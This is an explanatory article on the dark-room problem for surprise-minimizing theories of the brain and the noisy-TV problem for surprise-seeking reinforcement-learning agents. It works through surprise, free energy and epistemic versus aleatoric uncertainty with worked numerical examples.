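# The dark-room problem and the noisy-TV problem: why neither avoiding nor seeking surprise makes an agent curious

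## Surprise, its two sources, and three example rooms

The dark-room problem and the noisy-TV problem are objections to the idea that surprise alone can explain why animals explore, or can make an artificial agent explore. Surprise here means how improbable an observation was according to the observer's predictions. The dark-room problem arises in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, where some theories hold that a brain works to keep its surprise low. The noisy-TV problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and it affects agents whose reward increases with surprise.

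Most discussion of the dark room concerns the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. According to this principle, living things persist by avoiding observations that are improbable for their kind, and perception and action both serve that end. Critics object that an animal that did this should find the most predictable place within reach, a dark and silent room, and stay there. But animals play, wander and go to some trouble to explore new places. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a conversation between an information theorist (Christopher Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). The philosopher, though sympathetic to the theory, remarks that the principle "seems bizarre" at first sight.

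The noisy-TV problem comes from the opposite approach, rewarding surprise. Designers often add such a reward because many tasks give an agent almost no reward until it has nearly finished them. The agent should then seek out what it cannot yet predict, learn to predict it, and move on. This fails where part of the environment is random. Static on a television screen is as unpredictable after a million frames as after ten, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching it and has no reason to leave. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the difficulty to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curious machines, and Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call exploration that can withstand such noise an open problem.

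### Surprise, entropy and free energy

An observation is improbable only according to some model. An agent's generative model specifies which hidden states of the world are possible, how likely each one is, and how likely each observation is in each state. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, give the example of someone who opens the curtains on a street full of snow. Snow is the observation, and the hidden variables determine how its probability depends on the season, yesterday's weather and the forecast. The world may work quite differently from the agent's model.

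If the model gave an observation *o* the probability *p(o)*, the surprise of that observation is

$$-\log_2 p(o)$$

in units called bits. An observation that the model held to be certain has 0 bits of surprise, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3. (Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which only changes the unit.) When the agent is unsure about the hidden state, *p(o)* is an average: the probability of the observation in each possible state, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that state is.

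Surprise in this sense differs from the feeling of being startled, though the two often go together. Friston, Thornton and Clark give the example of seeing a pink elephant in the middle of the room. The sight would astonish anyone, yet "there is a pink elephant here" may be the interpretation that leaves the sensations least improbable. Modirshanechi and colleagues count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sort them into four families. The definition above belongs to the family that measures a mismatch between prediction and observation. Another family measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, which is called information gain below.

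Before an observation arrives, the agent can calculate how much surprise to expect by multiplying the surprise of each possible observation by that observation's probability and adding up the results. This sum is the entropy of the agent's prediction. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) also treats entropy as expected surprise. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so if those are wrong, the agent's actual average surprise can differ from the entropy.

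Surprise has one practical drawback for a theory of the brain, which is that it is hard to compute. An exact value of *p(o)* requires a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, and in a model of any richness there are far too many. Free energy gets round this. The agent holds an approximate belief *q(s)* about the hidden state *s*, and computes

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \log_2 p(o)$$

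The middle expression needs only the agent's belief and its generative model. Writing *p(o,s)* as *p(s|o)* times *p(o)* gives the right-hand expression. Its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the agent's belief is from the exact answer given by Bayes' rule. This divergence is zero only when the two match and is never negative, so free energy can't be smaller than surprise. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) presents this step in the same form.

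Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it rained or stayed dry overnight. It believes that the street is wet after rain with probability 0.9, and wet after a dry night (the street cleaners, say) with probability 0.1. It looks out and sees a wet street. The probability of that was 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit. While the agent still holds rain and no rain to be equally likely, its free energy is 1.74 bits. Once it has shifted its belief to 90% rain, as Bayes' rule requires, free energy comes down to 1 bit exactly, and no further change of mind about the weather will bring it lower. To get below 1 bit the agent needs either a different model or different observations, and it can get different observations by acting. That is the opening for the dark room. (For choosing between future courses of action the theory has a separate score, expected free energy, which also takes account of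 information.)

### Policies and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of what the agent currently observes. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect, usually with later rewards at a discount. Rewards that come from the task, such as a point for reaching the exit of a maze, are extrinsic. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience, whatever its success at the task. Hou and colleagues write the sum of the two as

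$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$$

where the weight β settles how much the intrinsic reward counts at time step *t*.

The intrinsic reward that matters most for the noisy television is surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, defined it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to the next observation, after a neural network had compressed the image into a shorter list of features. In practice they used the squared prediction error, which amounts to the same thing if the errors are assumed to follow a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on the quantity that these agents try to increase. Other designers have done the reverse and rewarded an agent for reaching states that its model considers probable.

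### Where surprise comes from

An agent can fail to predict an observation because it doesn't know a fact that would have let it predict correctly, or because the outcome is random. Uncertainty from ignorance is called epistemic, or reducible, because more data can remove it, while uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric, or irreducible.

Let θ stand for everything that is fixed but that the agent does not know: how a switch is wired, say, or how a coin is weighted. Then the surprise that the agent expects from its next observation splits exactly in two:

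$$\underbrace{H[o]}_{\text{expected surprise}} = \underbrace{I(o;\theta)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[o\mid\theta]}_{\text{expected irreducible surprise}}$$

Expected irreducible surprise is the surprise that would remain if the agent already knew θ, averaged over the possible values of θ according to the agent's current beliefs. Information gain is the average amount by which the observation should change those beliefs.

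The proof takes only Bayes' rule, by which the ratio of the agent's new belief in a value of θ to its old belief equals *p(o|θ)* divided by *p(o)*. Take logarithms of both sides:

$$\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid o)}{p(\theta)} = \big[-\log_2 p(o)\big] - \big[-\log_2 p(o\mid\theta)\big]$$

The right side is the surprise of the observation minus the surprise it would still have for someone who knew θ. If we average both sides over all the observations and values of θ that the agent considers possible, the left side becomes the information gain and the right side becomes the expected surprise minus its irreducible part.

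*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces this decomposition to Ash in 1965 and credits its present form in machine learning to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) use it to discuss the dark room and the noisy television together in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. They write that an agent that maximizes information gain seeks "exactly the surprise the model can explain away".

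*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the mathematics of the identity but argues that neither the two parts nor their sum is a suitable measure of a prediction's uncertainty. This objection matters a lot to someone who wants a trustworthy confidence score from a medical classifier, but it matters less here because we use the identity only to account for surprise, whose definition is not in dispute.

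*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. For example, a screen might show pictures that look random but come from a computer program with a fixed starting number. For an agent that models each picture as a fresh random draw, all of the surprise is irreducible. Another agent might have such programs among its hypotheses, and could then try to learn the starting number.

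### Three rooms

Suppose an agent stands in front of three doors. It knows what kind of room lies behind each, picks one, and spends ten time steps inside.

The dark room always looks the same, and the agent knows that it will. Every observation has probability 1 and therefore 0 bits of surprise, and the agent has nothing to find out about the room.

In the noise room, a screen shows one of eight images at each step, all equally likely, and the agent knows these odds. Each image has probability 1/8, so every step brings 3 bits of surprise. The agent already has the best possible model of the screen, so its information gain is zero and all 3 bits are irreducible. Burda and colleagues point out that in random environments, even an agent with a perfect model expects a reward for surprise equal to the entropy of what happens next.

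The box room has four switches, and the agent's only action there is to press one. Each switch has a fixed reading, 0 or 1, which appears when the agent presses it. At the start, the agent thinks both readings are equally likely. The first press of each switch brings 1 bit of surprise, all of it information gain, since someone who already knew the readings would not be surprised. Pressing the same switch again brings 0 bits, so once the agent has pressed all four, it has learned 4 bits and nothing in the room can surprise it any more, as in the dark room.

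| Room, over ten steps | Expected surprise | Information gain | Irreducible surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Noise room | 30 bits | 0 bits | 30 bits |
| Box room, all four switches pressed | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that minimizes surprise chooses the dark room, where it expects none, and one that maximizes surprise chooses the noise room, where it expects 30 bits, compared with 4 in the box room. Neither chooses the box room, the only one of the three with anything to learn. Both agents rank the rooms by the sum of information gain and irreducible surprise, differing only in its sign. Changing the sign reverses the ranking, which leaves the box room in the middle.

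Shut in the box room, the surprise minimizer presses one switch, gets an unavoidable 1 bit of surprise, and keeps pressing the same switch for the remaining nine steps, so it never learns the other three readings. The surprise maximizer presses all four switches in the first four steps, as a curious agent would. Surprise is a good guide to what is worth learning as long as nothing in reach is random. This may be part of why Burda and colleagues saw no trace of the noisy-TV problem in their video game experiments and had to build an environment with a television in it to show the effect.

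The maximizer's choice depends somewhat on the numbers. If a faint flicker worth 0.1 bits per step replaces the eight images, the noise room offers only 1 bit over ten steps, so the maximizer chooses the switches in the box room. Over more than forty steps, it chooses the flicker again, because the box room can never yield more than 4 bits, while even faint noise adds surprise without limit.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Half of the cells have fixed, learnable contents, and each of the others shows 200 fresh coin flips at every visit, which is 200 bits of irreducible surprise. One agent's reward was its raw prediction error. After 35,000 steps, its model's error on the learnable cells still averaged 7.11 over five runs. The lowest error any model can expect on the coin-flip cells is 7.07, which it gets by answering "half" for every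 flip. A different curiosity reward brought the error on the learnable cells down to 2.94 in the same number of steps, so the task was not too hard.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with one hidden bit and two places to gather data. Observations at the first place are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, while one look at the second reveals it. An agent that stays at the first place can collect data forever and remain exactly as uncertain about the bit, although its uncertainty is pure ignorance. Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible or not only relative to a way of collecting data. The same applies to the four readings in the box room, because the agent learns nothing more about them by staying in the noise room or by pressing the same switch again. Information gain therefore has to be calculated for particular actions, since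 an agent can know that it is ignorant without knowing where to go to learn more.

### A coin of unknown bias

Each room contains at most one kind of surprise, but most real observations involve both. A bent coin is about the simplest example. Suppose its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent considers every value equally likely.

The first flip brings 1 bit of expected surprise, because heads and tails are equally likely as far as the agent can tell. The irreducible part is the surprise that would remain if the agent knew the bias. This would be almost zero for a coin that nearly always lands heads and 1 bit for a fair coin. The average over all possible biases is 0.72 bits, and the other 0.28 bits are information gain.

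Say that the first flip comes up heads. By Bayes' rule the probability of heads on the second is now 2/3, and the entropy of a two-to-one prediction is 0.92 bits. The expected irreducible part is still 0.72, so the gain has shrunk to 0.20. (Tails would have given the same figures.)

| Flip | Expected surprise | Information gain | Irreducible surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
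| 2nd | 0.92 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 3rd | 0.87 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 10th | 0.78 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.72 bits |

The irreducible column stays the same because the agent cannot expect the coin to turn out more or less random than it now thinks. The gain falls towards zero but never reaches it, because the agent can always estimate the bias more precisely.

Adding up the two kinds of surprise causes more trouble if a fourth room contains the coin. Ten flips give about 8.4 bits of expected surprise, twice as much as the box room, so a surprise maximizer prefers the coin to the switches. But only 1.2 of those bits are information, whereas four switch presses would have given the agent 4 bits of information. The agent would need nearly 600 flips to learn as much from the coin.

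All these figures are expectations under the agent's own beliefs, which may not match the actual coin. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that information gain estimates how much uncertainty about future observations more data would remove in the long run, and that this estimate can be far off. For the first flip, the estimate is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, the surprise of a flip starts at 1 bit and eventually returns to 1 bit, so the true reduction is zero. If the coin has two heads, the surprise falls from 1 bit to zero, so the true reduction is 1 bit.

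## The objection that a surprise minimizer should stay in a dark room

The dark-room objection applies to animals the same reasoning that led the surprise minimizer into the dark room. Suppose that everything an animal does serves to keep its surprise low. Surprise can't be negative, so no place can be better than a room where the animal predicts every observation with certainty. Food and company would matter only if they lowered surprise, which they can't do when it is already zero. But an animal that stayed in the room would starve without reproducing, and real animals leave. The critic concludes that something besides low surprise must motivate them.

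A surprise minimizer could stay in the dark room until it starved, because its growing hunger would be easy to predict. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut while his brain correctly forecasts its signals: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Everyone agrees that a hungry person would leave to eat, but the critic is asking why minimizing surprise would make them do so.

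### How the objection arose

The worry is older than the free-energy principle. Andrew Sims's *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) finds a version of it in Freud, who in 1895 adopted Gustav Fechner's idea that the mind works to minimize a certain quantity. Freud had to add a "reality principle" to deal with much the same difficulty. In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford wrote that the cortex strives for perfect prediction, a kind of Nirvana "when nothing surprises you and new stimuli cause the merest ripple in your consciousness". Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) quotes this passage as the original formulation of the problem, though it notes that Mumford meant it as an observation and not an objection.

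In *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010), his first criticism of Friston, Christopher Thornton objected that the account was circular because an agent could form an internal structure to match its environment only if it already had that structure. He also asked what free energy added, since surprise alone seemed to provide the explanation. He did not raise the dark-room problem. Friston replied in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010) that natural selection can shape the structure of an agent's model, and that an agent can compute free energy but not surprise.

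In the 2012 dialogue by Friston, Thornton and Clark, Thornton turns the circularity into a dilemma. He imagines arriving at a football match to find the players all running around the edge of the pitch. He could reduce his surprise by deciding he is at an athletics meeting. But how surprising the scene is depends on the interpretation he starts with, so surprise reduction can't explain where interpretations come from. An agent with no interpretation, which takes its probabilities from how often it has met each piece of sensory data, would minimize surprise best by blocking out its senses, or by going to the least stimulating place it can find and never moving again. If theorists may credit an agent with any interpretation they like, they can avoid the dark-room problem, but the theory becomes true by definition. Otherwise, it makes a real but false prediction about behavior.

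Thornton describes four camera robots at a football stadium to show how much depends on the interpretation. All four minimize surprise, and each has a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image.

- One calculates how likely each color is from the way light falls on solid objects. It finds pink rather improbable and moves about to sharpen the blob's outline, crashing into a barrier on the way.
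- Another judges by the statistics of the image itself, finds nothing unusual, and does nothing.
- Another expects texture everywhere. It wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- The last one knows about football and animals, recognizes an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

We can't predict any of these behaviors from an instruction to minimize surprise until someone specifies the probabilities. The tartan flag in effect plays the role of the dark room for the third robot, although it is neither dark nor plain.

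### Learning from errors and acting to avoid them

Sun and Firestone direct the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories that say the brain mainly works to reduce errors in its own predictions. In these theories, prediction error plays the role of surprise. Discussions of them often conflate the claim that the brain learns by correcting its prediction errors with the claim that it chooses actions to avoid such errors, but only the claim about action gives rise to the dark-room objection.

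In Sims's account of learning, the brain's model has layers, and each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. When a prediction fails, the mismatch passes upward and the higher layer revises its beliefs, more so if it treats the mismatch as reliable. This process does not determine where an animal goes. Suppose an agent learns this way but moves at random, so that its errors change its beliefs but not its movements. In the box room, it would take about eight presses on average to try all four switches, and it would then predict every reading. In the noise room, if it did not know the odds beforehand, it would learn that the eight images are equally likely.

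An agent can even learn by reducing its prediction errors while choosing actions that increase them. Burda and colleagues trained video game agents that did both, using surprise as the reward.

In the dialogue, Friston lists several ancestors of his principle, from Hermann von Helmholtz's idea of perception as unconscious inference to predictive coding, and says that it adds to them the claim that "action should also minimize free energy". This may mean no more than that an agent acts to remove its current prediction errors. In Sims's account of a simple movement, for example, the brain predicts the bodily sensations that the movement would produce, and reflexes then move the body until the prediction comes true. An agent that acted only in this way would not go looking for a dark room, though once it had got used to one, it would have no reason to leave. To seek one out, an agent has to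 compare future courses of action by how much surprise each would bring.

An experiment in which neurons signal prediction errors supports the claim about learning, but does not show that the animal prefers places where those neurons are quiet. Klein himself accepts some of the smaller theories. In *Predictive Processing*, a letter he archived without publishing, Klein (2020) counts Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex among the successes, along with reinforcement learning from errors in predicted reward.

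### Rollercoasters, poetry and charity

Defenders of predictive processing often reply that the brain minimizes prediction error on average and in the long run. Jakob Hohwy writes in *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* that error will rise after a while in the dark room, because hunger, thirst and loneliness are states we don't expect to be in for long. This reply depends on people's expectations about their own states, but another version depends only on learning. Exploring causes some surprise now but makes the explorer better at predicting later.

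Learning alone can't repay the cost, however. Let *X* be what the agent would observe by exploring, and *Y* what it will observe later whether it explores or not. Then

$$H[X] + H[Y\mid X] \;\ge\; H[Y]$$

where *H[Y|X]* is the surprise that the agent still expects from *Y* once it has seen *X*. The left side is the expected total for an agent that explores, and the right side is the total for one that doesn't. What the agent learns from *X* can make *Y* less surprising, but never by more than the surprise of *X* itself. So exploration can lower the total only if it changes what the agent does next.

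Suppose the doors of the dark room and the noise room are unlabeled. An agent that picks a door at random expects 16 bits of surprise over ten steps, 1 from finding out which room it is in and an average of 15 from the images. If a sign shows which door is which, reading it produces 1 bit of surprise, and the agent can then enter the dark room and have no more. On the long-run reply, a surprise minimizer therefore has a reason to seek information, but here it uses the information to find the dark room.

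Sun and Firestone object that much of what people do doesn't seem aimed at improving their predictions. People dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and sometimes they seek out surprise for the thrill. Sun and Firestone note that Andy Clark, a leading defender of predictive processing, concedes that not all such motives reduce to useful exploration, even over the long term. Clark states the worry at least as strongly as his critics do, asking in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* whether a constant drive to reduce error would make a person "fundamentally novelty-averse".

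These examples count most against theories that claim to explain the whole mind. Hohwy has claimed that minimizing prediction error explains "perception and action and everything mental in between", so a single activity that doesn't serve that end would refute his claim. It wouldn't refute a theory that covers only vision. Sun and Firestone offer no measurements, and a defender could say that the rollercoaster rider learns something about fear, or that the poem helps the reader understand other people. But the defender would then have to explain why someone rides the same rollercoaster ten times. It would be more convincing to predict in advance which pastimes lower a person's long-run prediction error, and then check.

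Another reply, which Sun and Firestone credit to Friston, is that people have predictions about themselves, including a prediction that they don't linger in dark rooms. Staying would then produce error, and leaving would remove it. Sun and Firestone accept that this gets the agent out of the room, but they worry that it makes the theory too flexible, and they compare it with a dispute over behaviorism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behavior by reinforcement, roughly the rewards that have followed it. Noam Chomsky pointed out in 1959 that children talk to themselves and imitate the sounds of cars and airplanes when nobody rewards them. Skinner's answer was that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or a phrase that would fit any behavior. Sun and Firestone think the reply to the dark-room problem faces the same choice. It may be false, because people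 may not really predict how long they will stay in rooms. If they do, the theorist can also explain dancing by a prediction that we won't stay still, and charity by a prediction that we will do good deeds, and no behavior could count against the theory.

In reply to the article, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend expectations of this kind in *Controlled Optimism*, and Seth and colleagues (2020) appeal to information seeking.

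### Motivation without desires

Klein's challenge extends beyond the dark room to any action. In his letter, he says predictive processing has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" to work with. Philosophers usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. A thirsty woman, for example, drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. According to predictive processing, she predicts that she is drinking, notices that she isn't, and removes the mismatch by drinking. But she could also remove it by predicting that she will stay thirsty, which is less trouble than finding water, so the theory has to explain why she gets up to drink instead.

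One solution is to make some predictions so firm that no evidence can revise them. If "I drink when I'm thirsty" can't change, then drinking is the only way to remove the error. But people sometimes go thirsty on purpose, for example during a religious fast. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) sets out Klein's argument with the case of someone who learns that the water is contaminated. Her prediction has to resist evidence for thirst to move her, but if it can't be revised at all, she will drink the contaminated water. The theorist can add exceptions for contaminated water, fasting and every other situation she might meet, but Klein finds it implausible that anyone's expectations include such a list. If she has desires, she can stop wanting tap water and keep all her other beliefs.

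Junker and colleagues also argue that an agent with only predictions would struggle to choose between actions. Because it can't compare the values of different actions, it needs long conditional predictions about what it will do under every combination of circumstances, and the choice soon becomes intractable. They add that newer versions of the theory, which score courses of action by expected free energy, do contain something like desires. So the challenge applies mainly to the older versions, which use only predictions.

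Klein also argues in his letter that correcting errors may be too slow for an animal that has to act quickly, such as one with a lion approaching. He imagines opening his front door and seeing an elephant in the living room. His brain's higher levels must replace a badly wrong model of the room, and all they receive from below is an error signal. If the signal only indicates whether the latest guess was right, the brain has to go through its guesses one by one, which takes about 500 guesses on average with a thousand equally likely candidates. If the signal is rich enough to identify the elephant at once, the lower levels could have sent a description of the elephant instead, and the separate prediction has wasted bandwidth. Klein concludes that error correction is worthwhile in some tasks and not in others, and that nobody should assume it is worthwhile everywhere. He quotes W. Ross Ashby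 and Roger Conant, whose theorem about regulators and models Friston often cites, calling control by error a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation".

The elephant argument is about how brains send signals, so someone could accept it and still hold that animals behave as if they minimized free energy. Klein answers this separately in his 2018 paper. He allows that the free-energy principle might avoid the dark-room problem, but only as a highly idealized model that, like a frictionless plane, is literally false of real creatures. He also thinks that real animals may have many kinds of motivational states consistent with such a principle.

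### Survival and offspring

In his 2024 book *Living on Earth*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith notes that a dark room has limited appeal and is a biological dead end. He takes both points as signs that perception and action have some purpose besides reducing surprise: "There's more to life than that." Lundh (2026) quotes this passage in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* and replies that the objection fails because surprise is always relative to a creature's own model, and human models make dark rooms unattractive.

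That may explain why people dislike dark rooms, but Godfrey-Smith's remark about a dead end raises another difficulty. Natural selection favors creatures that leave descendants, which can conflict with lasting a long time in familiar conditions. A Pacific salmon swims up a river to spawn and dies soon afterwards. Friston's summary of his principle in the dialogue, "avoid surprises and you will last longer", doesn't obviously describe the salmon. He also mentions that some researchers treat evolutionary fitness and negative free energy as the same quantity. If they are right, a salmon that stayed at sea would have higher free energy than one that spawned. But Klein objects in his notes that existing is different from being well adapted, because evolution also requires reproduction, and he finds very little about reproduction in work on the free-energy principle.

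### What each version of the theory has to answer

Sims argues that the dark-room problem combines several concerns that call for different answers. One is about niche, because a theorist who says that an animal acts to minimize surprise must also say which surroundings it will seek and why they aren't a dark room. Another is about exploration, because an animal that seeks only its usual surroundings still wouldn't play or take advantage of a sudden windfall. A third is about empirical content, because a theory that can accommodate any niche and any behavior may predict nothing. How pressing each concern is depends on how much the theorist wants to explain.

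| What surprise minimization is supposed to explain | What the theorist still has to answer |
|---|---|
| Some of perception | None of the three, since the theory makes no claim about action |
| Some of perception and some of action | What else drives action, and how it works together with prediction |
| Everything the brain does | Niche and exploration, including where the animal's fixed expectations come from |
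| All of life, including evolution | Above all, empirical content |

A theorist who chooses the second row can answer all three concerns by saying that a separate reward-seeking process gets the animal out of the room. Few defenders of the theory want this answer, because they value the theory for explaining perception and action by a single principle. Clark proposes that the brain's predictive model determines when the reward-seeking process takes over. Sims thinks this puts the theory back in the third row, because surprise minimization then controls behavior again.

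In the third row, the usual answer about niche is that the brain expects the bodily states in which its species thrives, so hunger and thirst are surprising. This answer does not by itself explain exploration. Sims quotes Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so improbable for her. Sims replies that she also has a deeper expectation of keeping herself fed, which the ticket helps to fulfill. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, also treat exploration as a separate question from niche, which they regard as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

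An animal can't have learned all of its deeper expectations from its surroundings, because different species share the same surroundings and expect different things. Sims therefore thinks that a theorist in the third row must either find another source for these expectations or move to the fourth row, where evolution supplies them by a process that itself minimizes surprise. But the concern about empirical content is most serious there. Sims replies that biologists accept natural selection even though its link with biological function also seems to hold by definition, and that a very general principle can still be useful by constraining hypotheses about particular mechanisms. Klein doubts that this is enough, because a tautology may give us a reason to believe something without explaining why it happens. On either view, someone who says that people leave dark rooms because they expect to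 be elsewhere needs evidence for that expectation besides the fact that they leave.

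## The reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects

Defenders of the free-energy principle usually answer the dark-room objection by denying that a dark room has low surprise. The critic calculates surprise from a model of the room alone. The animal's own model, shaped by evolution and learning, covers its whole way of life, including food, company, daylight and a normal body temperature. For most animals, a long spell of darkness is improbable under this model, so an animal that keeps its surprise low will leave the room.

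Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, use a rabbit to explain where such a model comes from. Someone who watched a rabbit would usually find it eating, sheltering, sleeping or mating, which are its characteristic states, and hardly ever in a condition that would kill it. For a human, the characteristic states include a body temperature of about 37 °C. A reading of 29 or 41 °C is very improbable for a living person and also a sign of danger, so avoiding improbable readings helps to keep the person alive. A long stay in a dark room is likewise improbable for a human, although they add that "a bat might" expect it.

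*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* puts the difference in symbols. *H[S]* is the long-run surprise over states as such, and *H[S|m]* is the long-run surprise given a particular model *m*. One way to write out the second quantity is

$$-\sum_s P(s)\,\log_2 p(s\mid m) \;=\; H[S] + \mathrm{KL}\big[P(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid m)\big]$$

where *P(s)* is the share of its time that the creature spends in state *s*, and *p(s|m)* is the probability of that state in its model. The critic counts only *H[S]*, which is zero for a creature that never leaves the dark room. The defender adds the divergence between how the creature lives and how its model says creatures like it live.

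Suppose a day animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among eight daylight scenes. A cave animal's model gives darkness 99% and divides the remaining 1% among the same scenes.

| Surprise per step | Day animal | Cave animal |
|---|---|---|
| In darkness | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits |
| In daylight | 3.0 bits | 9.6 bits |

The day animal leaves the dark room and the cave animal stays, although the room is the same for both. The day animal's surprise in daylight is about as high as the earlier surprise minimizer expected in the noise room, which was the worst of its three rooms. Daylight is still the better choice for the day animal because darkness would surprise it more than twice as much.

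Under this reply, the day animal leaves the dark but does not become curious. Its surprise is 3.0 bits per step whether it wanders among all eight scenes or stares at one of them forever. If one scene had a probability of 15%, the animal would minimize its surprise, at 2.7 bits per step, by finding that scene and staying there, in a bright room that never changes instead of a dark one.

### Forecasts and preferences

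The day animal expects to spend 1% of its life in darkness, but its forecast for the next moment can be very different, because darkness tends to last. If dark spells last twenty steps on average, an animal already in the dark should give darkness a 95% probability at the next step, so continued darkness brings 0.07 bits of surprise. An animal that minimized surprise relative to these forecasts would stay in the dark, like Klein's man with his eyes shut, who correctly predicts that he will get hungrier.

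The reply therefore works only if the animal judges the room by its long-run expectations. Active inference, the version of the theory for choosing actions, allows for this by giving an agent two sets of probabilities. One is its forecast of what it will observe if it follows a given plan. The other is its prior preferences, the probabilities it assigns in advance to its own future observations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, call the divergence between the two the plan's risk, which is part of its expected free energy. If the day animal plans to stay in the dark, it forecasts darkness with certainty while its preferences give darkness a probability of 1%, so the risk is 6.6 bits per step even though the forecast is correct. The hungry man's forecast of a long hunger likewise counts against staying, because his preferences give it a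 low probability.

### Expectations that experience wears down

So far we have assumed that the day animal's expectations stay the same however long it sits in the dark. But if it learned them from experience, more experience should change them. Bruineberg and colleagues measure the strength of some of their agent's expectations by the number of past observations behind them. The more past observations there are, the more slowly new ones change the expectations. They call this the agent's "inertia".

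Suppose a day animal's 1% expectation of darkness has the weight of 100 past observations, one of darkness and 99 spread evenly over the eight scenes. If the animal is free to go, it will leave at once. But suppose a rockfall traps it in a cave, where each step in the dark counts as one more observation.

| Steps in the dark | Probability of darkness | Surprise of darkness | Surprise of a daylight scene |
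|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6.6 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 12 | 12% | 3.1 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 99 | 50% | 1.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| 999 | 91% | 0.1 bits | 6.5 bits |

After twelve steps, the dark is less surprising than any daylight scene, and the animal would stay even if someone cleared the entrance. After 99 steps, it gives darkness a probability of about 50%. A stronger initial expectation only delays the change in preference. If the initial 1% probability of darkness carried the weight of 10,000 past observations, the change would take 1,138 steps in the dark. The account therefore implies that anyone imprisoned for long enough would come to prefer the cell.

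The reply therefore needs expectations that persist despite contrary experience, and its defenders usually appeal to precision to explain them. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a prediction with a narrow spread has high precision. When a prediction and a measurement disagree, Bayes' rule gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose a person's brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and the senses measure 35 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The precisions are 100 and 4, so the brain's estimate falls only to 36.9 °C, and the mismatch with the senses persists until the person does something to get warm. If the standard deviations were swapped, the estimate would fall to 35.1 °C, and the next reading of 35 °C would cause hardly any error.

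High precision alone, like a large number of past observations, doesn't stop new evidence from changing an expectation. After 25 readings of 35 °C, the first brain's estimate would have fallen to 36 °C, halfway to expecting the cold. Something has to exempt the expectation from learning or keep renewing it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* builds the exemption into its theory by treating an agent's beliefs about the goals it will reach as fixed and independent of sensory input. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that some predictions about the body are innate and come with high precision, and that basic bodily mechanisms keep them in place.

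Fink and Zednik (2017), in *Meeting in the Dark Room*, show why it matters that some predictions really are exempt from revision. If the upper levels of an animal's model predict change and exploration, those predictions fail in a dark room, while the lower levels, which predict more darkness, make no errors. The animal could remove the error at the top by leaving, or it could lower the precision of its predictions of change and stay. If every prediction can be revised, the theory can explain the animal's staying as well as its leaving.

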